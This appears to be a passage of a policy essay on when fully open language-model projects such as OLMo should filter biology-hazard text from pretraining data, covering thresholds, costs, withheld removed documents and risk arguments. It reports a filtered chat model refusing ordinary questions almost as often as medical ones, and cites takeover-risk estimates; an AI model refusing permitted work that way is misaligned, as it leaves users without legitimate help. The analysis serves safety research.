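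Removing harmless text may also hurt models more as projects use more compute. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies filters for quality rather than hazards, and finds that the best filter for language models can be no filter. If large models can learn something useful even from poor web pages, discarding a sixth of a corpus, including good medical writing, removes text they could have learned from.

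Filters also miss some hazardous documents. The blocklist caught 98 percent of the worrying documents in the team's test set, but that set was mostly scientific papers and rewritten versions of them. The blocklist's terms are English scientific vocabulary, so it would probably miss a paper describing the same experiment in Chinese or Russian. If an unfiltered model writes part of the corpus, that synthetic text can bring back facts that the filter removed elsewhere, so a project would have to filter it too.

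Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of their filter's labels and found that a slight rise in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate, but it removes more good text.

Filtering can also make a chat model harder to control. Rathi and Radford taught their filtered models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Models trained with the finer filter learned the distinction about as well as the unfiltered model, or better. A project that filters whole documents should therefore test its chat model for needless refusals.

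### Publishing everything except the removed text

O'Brien and colleagues published their models and filtering code but withheld the documents that the filter removed. This is consistent with full openness, which covers only training data, because the model wasn't trained on the removed documents.

Without the removed documents, though, researchers couldn't easily count the filter's mistakes or measure what the model would have learned from a particular group of papers. A vaccine researcher who suspects that the filter discarded half of her field's papers would have to rely on the project's own account.

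Publishing the removed documents would save an attacker much of the work of finding hazardous text, because the file would be labelled as the hazardous part of the corpus. A narrow filter would make the file more useful to the attacker, because fewer of the documents in it would be harmless.

Withholding the removed text gives only partial protection when the original corpus is public. O'Brien and colleagues started from a public web dataset, so someone with their code could probably rerun the filter and keep what it rejects. The same would be true of Olmo 3, because people have already downloaded its unfiltered mix and pool. A project gets more protection from filtering text it hasn't yet released, such as a newly converted collection of academic papers.

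As a compromise between publishing the removed text and hiding it, a fully open project could share it only with researchers who apply for access, as WMDP does with its collection of hazardous biology papers. The project could also publish statistics on the removed documents by journal and subject, which would let outsiders spot overfiltering without giving them the text.

Roland and colleagues train a model with small add-on modules, each of which learns mostly from one sensitive field, such as virology. Deleting the module leaves a model that behaves much like one trained on filtered data. A project could publish the model without its virology module and share the module only with vetted researchers. In their tests, removing a module withstood retraining about as well as filtering did, but the simulated attacker retrained on only about half a million tokens, several hundred times fewer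 than in Deep Ignorance. The project would also have to withhold the virology text used to train the module and any checkpoints that still contained the module, so the full model would no longer be fully open.

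## When a fully open project should begin filtering

Filtering removes more knowledge and takes proportionally fewer resources as models grow, so a fully open project has to decide when to start. Neither Ai2 nor Hugging Face appears to have said publicly when it would do so. Avijit Ghosh, a Hugging Face researcher, co-authored Casper and colleagues' review of open problems, which treats training data curation as a key safety measure, but that doesn't commit the company. Ai2 announced another week of fully open releases on 30 November 2026, so the question will probably remain relevant.

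A project could decide when to begin filtering based on training compute, a knowledge test, evidence of practical help, or a comparison with other open models. It could also filter from its first model on. The cut-offs below are illustrative, and no developer or government has adopted them.

### A line in parameters or compute

The easiest rule to apply is to filter once the next model will exceed a certain size or amount of training compute. The project needs only its training plan to apply this rule, because it knows both numbers before it builds the corpus. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) calls size an imperfect but usable proxy for risk, because much larger models are often more capable.

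If the threshold for filtering were 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, Olmo 3 32B would be just above it and K2-Horizon 7B just below, even though K2-Horizon 7B scores 18 points higher on graduate-level science.

The compute threshold fails even more clearly for specialist models. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) explains that these models are smaller than frontier language models because they train mostly on biological data. A 3B protein model can be useful for work on viruses even if its training used less than a hundredth of the threshold compute.

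### A hazardous-knowledge score

A project could instead start filtering when it expects its next model to pass a certain score on WMDP-Bio. Unlike compute, the score measures roughly the knowledge that a filter removes. The project would test its newest finished model, both in the ordinary format and with the answer options hidden, and use the results to estimate the next model's score. An illustrative cut-off is 65 percent in the ordinary format, about 20 points below gpt-oss-120b's score, which leaves some room for a stronger model trained on the same corpus.

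A model can score above the cut-off by guessing well, without knowing much biology, since OLMo 2 32B got half the questions right without seeing them. The cut-off could also miss a model that scores badly but can find and use papers through a search tool.

The WMDP score also becomes less informative once filtering begins. O'Brien and colleagues built their blocklist from the same collection of papers that the WMDP questions came from. Such a filter removes the test's source material, so the score may fall further than the model's wider knowledge of the subject. A project should keep a second test that shares no source material with the filter.

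### A harder test or an uplift trial

Developers' thresholds concern practical help, so a project might want evidence that its model provides such help before it starts filtering. It could start once its newest model, tested with a browser and without refusals, matches trained virologists on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test. Or it could wait until a laboratory trial shows that people do better with the model than without it.

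A trial result is a poor trigger for filtering because a trial the size of Hong and colleagues' could easily miss a doubling of novices' success rate. A project that waited for a clear result might therefore leave its corpus unfiltered for too long. The models tested would also be months old by the time the results were reported.

The virology test can err in the other direction. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 and two other models outperformed expert virologists on it. OpenAI had rated o3 below its High threshold. A project that used this test might therefore start filtering before its model reached any developer's threshold. That is tolerable because filtering takes so few resources.

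### Distance from the strongest unfiltered open model

Under the marginal-risk argument, a project should filter only when its next model would come close to the strongest unfiltered model that people can already download. The best open models score about 86 percent on WMDP-Bio, so with an illustrative margin of 5 points, a project would start filtering when it expects its next model to score about 81 percent.

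The Chinese company Moonshot AI has adopted a similar standard for hacking. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed cyber-related data when training Kimi K3.1 Pro because it doesn't want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If "absolute" includes closed models, this standard is loose, because Moonshot could meet it while releasing the most capable hacking model that anyone can download, as long as some closed model was better.

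A project that uses this rule has to know whether the stronger model is unfiltered. Casper and colleagues note that model documentation often omits how much data the developer removed. In an opinion piece for Transformer, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call this kind of comparison a moving target. If all developers followed the rule, they might never have to start filtering.

The rule can also require filtering too soon, when all open models are weak. EleutherAI believed GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest public dense model in 2022, so the rule might well have required filtering for it, even though it probably had too little knowledge to help anyone cause harm.

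### Filtering from the first model on

A project that filters every corpus doesn't need to forecast hazardous capabilities. It learns how its filter behaves while mistakes still have minor consequences, and it never publishes an unfiltered corpus that someone else could use to train a larger model. It only has to measure how accurate the filter is and how much capability the model loses.

For Pythia's 70-million-parameter model this would have been a waste, because the model could hardly have retained the removed text.

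Filtering early may also create false confidence. O'Brien (2026) worries in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that companies treat filtering as a robust solution, and that his own *Deep Ignorance* study may have presented it too favorably. The AI Security Institute reports that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights. A project that filtered its 3B model as an extra precaution could later cite the same filter to justify publishing a model that it should have kept private.

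### The rules applied to four models

The table treats each model as a project's planned next release. An asterisk marks an answer that relies on an estimate or a guess because a score is missing.

| Rule, with illustrative cut-off | Pythia 12B | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 2 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of 10²⁴ FLOP or more | No | No | No | Yes |
| WMDP-Bio score of 65 percent or more | No* | No* | Yes | Yes* |
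| Level with virologists on text-only virology questions | No* | No* | No* | Probably not* |
| Within 5 points of the best unfiltered open model on WMDP-Bio | No* | No* | No | Probably not* |
| From the first model on | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Twelve of these answers depend on a hazard test, and only two of the twelve use published scores, both for OLMo 2 7B. The guesses for Pythia are fairly reliable, because its largest model scores around chance even on general academic questions. SmolLM3's estimated score of 60 percent is less reliable, because it could easily be off by the 5 points that separate it from the cut-off.

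Small changes to the cut-offs change which OLMo models need a filter, so a project that picked its cut-offs after seeing its scores could get whichever answer it wanted. If the WMDP-Bio line were 70 percent, OLMo 2 7B would no longer need a filter. If the comparison margin were 10 points, Olmo 3 32B would probably need one, because its estimated score is 75 to 80 percent.

### Why a rule has to use a forecast

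The table is easier to fill in now than it would have been for the teams that trained these models. A project can measure a model only after deciding what to train it on, and by then several things have happened:

1. The project has fixed its corpus and spent weeks training on it.
2. The hazardous text has influenced the weights. Casper and colleagues warn that poor data curation may become apparent only at the end of a long run, when the remedy may be to retrain from scratch.
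3. The project or other developers may have started to use the same corpus for larger models, as happened with the Pile.
4. If the project has published the weights and the corpus, it can't recall the copies.

A low score on the last model is therefore not enough to justify leaving the next corpus unfiltered. Let s be the last model's score, g the gain the project expects, e the amount by which it could be wrong, and T the cut-off. The project should start when

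s + g + e ≥ T.

For example, if a project's best model so far scored 55 percent, the next is expected to gain 7 points, and that forecast could be 5 points too low, the next model could score 67 percent. If the cut-off is 65 percent, the project should filter the next model's training corpus, even though its best model is still 10 points below the cut-off. The allowance for error must also cover capabilities that people might later add through fine-tuning and tools.

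Even specialists get such forecasts wrong. In summer 2025, O'Brien argued that a model with a search tool would offer attackers limited uplift because they could use the search tool themselves. By autumn 2026 he considered this a poor forecast, based too much on the chatbots of the time. He knows how to code, yet AI agents that run his experiments around the clock help him a great deal. Software is much easier to automate than laboratory work, so the same may not be true of virology.

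Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the risk from open models "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance" (quoted in AE Studio, 2026). This makes sense for decisions about release, but a fully open project can't test a model before choosing its corpus. The modular training that AE Studio developed with Anthropic would ease the problem. A project could train on the virology papers, test the model with and without its virology module, and then decide whether to delete the module. AE Studio reports that one modular model matched several separately trained models at every scale tested, though this is the company's account of its own research.

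### An example with ten times Olmo 3's compute

Suppose Ai2 plans a model with ten times Olmo 3 32B's training compute, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It could keep 32 billion parameters and train on 55 trillion tokens, or build a dense model with 100 billion parameters and train on 17.6 trillion. Both plans slightly exceed the EU's compute threshold, so Ai2 would have to assess the model's risks, but it would not have to filter anything.

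The planned model is far above the illustrative compute line. To forecast its WMDP-Bio score, Ai2 could start from K2-Horizon 32B, which used a bit under half as much compute and probably scores around 85 percent. Ai2's recipe may teach less biology, judging by Olmo 3's medical scores, so a fair guess for the new model is 75 to 88 percent. That whole range is above the knowledge rule's cut-off of 65, so that rule would require filtering. The comparison rule's cut-off of 81 is inside the range, so under that rule Ai2 should filter if it plans for the upper end. Ai2 has no basis for forecasting the virology score until it runs that test on Olmo 3.

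At the rate measured in *Deep Ignorance* and $2 per GPU-hour, the filter would cost about $580,000 for 55 trillion tokens or $180,000 for 17.6 trillion. Training would cost roughly $27.5 million, ten times as much as for Olmo 3. If Ai2 trained on unfiltered text and its tests then showed that it shouldn't release the model, it would lose about that amount, either by training again or by shelving the model. On money alone, filtering first is worthwhile if

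p × f × $27.5 million > cost of the filter,

where p is the chance that the tests would stop the release of an unfiltered model, and f is the chance that the filter would have prevented this. If f is one half, p has to exceed about 4 percent for the 32B plan and 1.3 percent for the 100B plan. Staff time and pilot models might double these figures. They would still be low for a model that may know as much biology as gpt-oss-120b and reason better.

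The calculation leaves out the value of the harmless biology the filter would remove and the harm an unfiltered release might cause. It does not apply to a project that would publish its model regardless of the test results, because it would never lose the $27.5 million.

### Starting too early and starting too late

Filtering too early costs money and removes some useful text. If Ai2 had filtered Olmo 3's corpus for no benefit, it could have put the removed documents back for the next model. O'Brien and colleagues came to see underfiltering as the more common concern, although their benchmarks contained little specialist biology.

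If a project starts filtering too late, the unfiltered weights remain in circulation for as long as people keep copies, and the project may not find out if someone misuses them. CBS News reports that Anthropic discovered people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and that it could do so partly because Claude runs on a closed system. Ai2, by contrast, can't see what someone does with OLMo on a home computer. Özcan and colleagues caution that a lack of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety.

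Starting to filter late could harm the open projects themselves, because one serious misuse could well make funders and hosting platforms less willing to support a project like OLMo. Writing in Transformer, the same three researchers go further and say that one serious misuse could end openness altogether. That is probably too strong, since governments can't recall published models either.

Not every project should filter, even though only one of the mistakes is permanent. A model with 135 million parameters is so unlikely to help a weapon-maker that even a modest loss of useful text may matter more. At 32 billion parameters, with the next model likely to contain considerably more knowledge, the permanent mistake deserves much more weight.

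### Greenblatt's weighing of deaths against the benefits of open weights

Some people think developers should tolerate a real risk of biological attacks for the sake of open weights. Greenblatt made the most explicit version of this argument in 2025. He estimated that releasing open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-guarded closed models had this ability. This level of ability is roughly Anthropic's lower threshold.

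Greenblatt's estimate starts from COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He guessed that the open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. A rise of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his higher total requires either a rise of about 0.33 points or pandemics worse than COVID-19. He called the estimate quite uncertain and said it depends a lot on how many moderately competent bioterrorists there are.

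He then compared these deaths with the risk of people losing control of far more powerful AI systems. Open models may reduce this risk, because researchers outside the big companies can modify them and study their internals, and because they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 percent, and expected perhaps 20 percent of people to die from a takeover and other causes, which is 1.6 billion of the world's 8 billion people. Open models would need to reduce this number by only one part in 16,000 to offset a year of deaths from biological weapons.

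The argument depends on how large the danger from powerful AI is and whether open models reduce it. If the expected deaths were a thousand times lower, open models would have to prevent about 6 percent of them, which is far harder to believe. Greenblatt also accepted that open models can speed up work on more capable AI, which would increase the danger. He concluded that he would neither campaign for such releases nor advise people worried about AI takeover to campaign against them.

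None of this is an argument against filtering. Greenblatt wrote that companies releasing such models should at least filter out virology data and publicly support better screening of DNA orders. Safety researchers would get almost everything they need from a filtered model. One reply to him was that these researchers rarely use the largest open models and mostly work with ones of about 8 to 32 billion parameters. If that is right, OLMo already provides much of the research benefit at a size where the hazard is still fairly low. His figure of 100,000 deaths also covers all open models above the threshold together, so one more unfiltered OLMo would add far fewer.

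### RAND's layered defence

RAND's August 2026 strategy treats model safeguards as one part of a larger system. Three of its nine measures restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, including safeguards for open models. One expands screening of customers and of the materials needed for a weapon. Three are meant to deter attackers through early warning, attribution and a fast response to outbreaks. The other two monitor how people use AI models and share warning signs between companies and governments.

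A filter would matter most against a lone attacker with few resources, because RAND thinks a lack of information or materials may stop such a person. A state programme could work around the filter. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra says that tamper-resistant safeguards would be ideal but that developers may never achieve them. She wants obstacles at every stage of an attack instead. By filtering, a fully open project can add an obstacle at the stage where an attacker gathers information.

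RAND warns that some safeguards take years to build and that waiting until the risks are undeniable would leave a dangerous gap, though it doesn't say at what size an open project should begin filtering. For a project like OLMo, this is a reason to develop and test a filter before any of its models needs one. Other layers of protection may not make this less urgent, since RAND describes today's safeguards as fragmented and not designed to work together.

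### Smaller first steps

A project that isn't ready to filter its whole corpus could start with the mid-training data, where projects tend to concentrate specialist text. Filtering 100 billion tokens would cost only about $1,000 at the *Deep Ignorance* rate, though virology papers in the main corpus would remain. In one case, partial filtering weakened a capability without removing it. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed cyber material from its mid-training data and its reinforcement learning tasks. The filtered model scored 81.0 percent on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent for a version without these measures. The Indian Express adds that nobody has independently verified the results and that the filtered model still beat its predecessor.

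A project could also filter only newly collected science papers, such as Ai2's next batch of academic PDFs, before their first release. Guerra told Axios that legitimate scientists could have tiered access to the biological datasets most open to misuse. The same arrangement would suit the removed papers. Axios notes that restricting public data could slow scientific progress.

Before filtering a large corpus, a project should test its filter on two models of around 7 billion parameters, one trained with the filter and one without. Casper and colleagues cite gpt-oss as a case where filtering was ineffective. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), EleutherAI's Stella Biderman says such work is too expensive and slow for most academic and non-profit groups. Smaller groups could reuse EleutherAI's filter.

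Whatever it filters, a project can publish its filtering code and two error rates: the share of removed documents that were harmless and the share of hazardous documents the filter missed. The second rate is harder to estimate because the missed documents are scattered through the text the project kept. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 random documents from a filtered corpus and find nothing hazardous. By the rule of three, the true share is probably below 3 in 10,000. In a corpus of 400 million documents, that could still mean 120,000 hazardous ones, so a useful estimate needs a much larger sample or a targeted search.

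Outsiders can help with that search if the training data is public. In September 2026, Ai2 described how the company Goodfire traced a model's unwanted behaviour to individual examples in Ai2's published post-training data. If similar methods work on pretraining text, researchers could trace a hazardous answer to the documents the filter missed.
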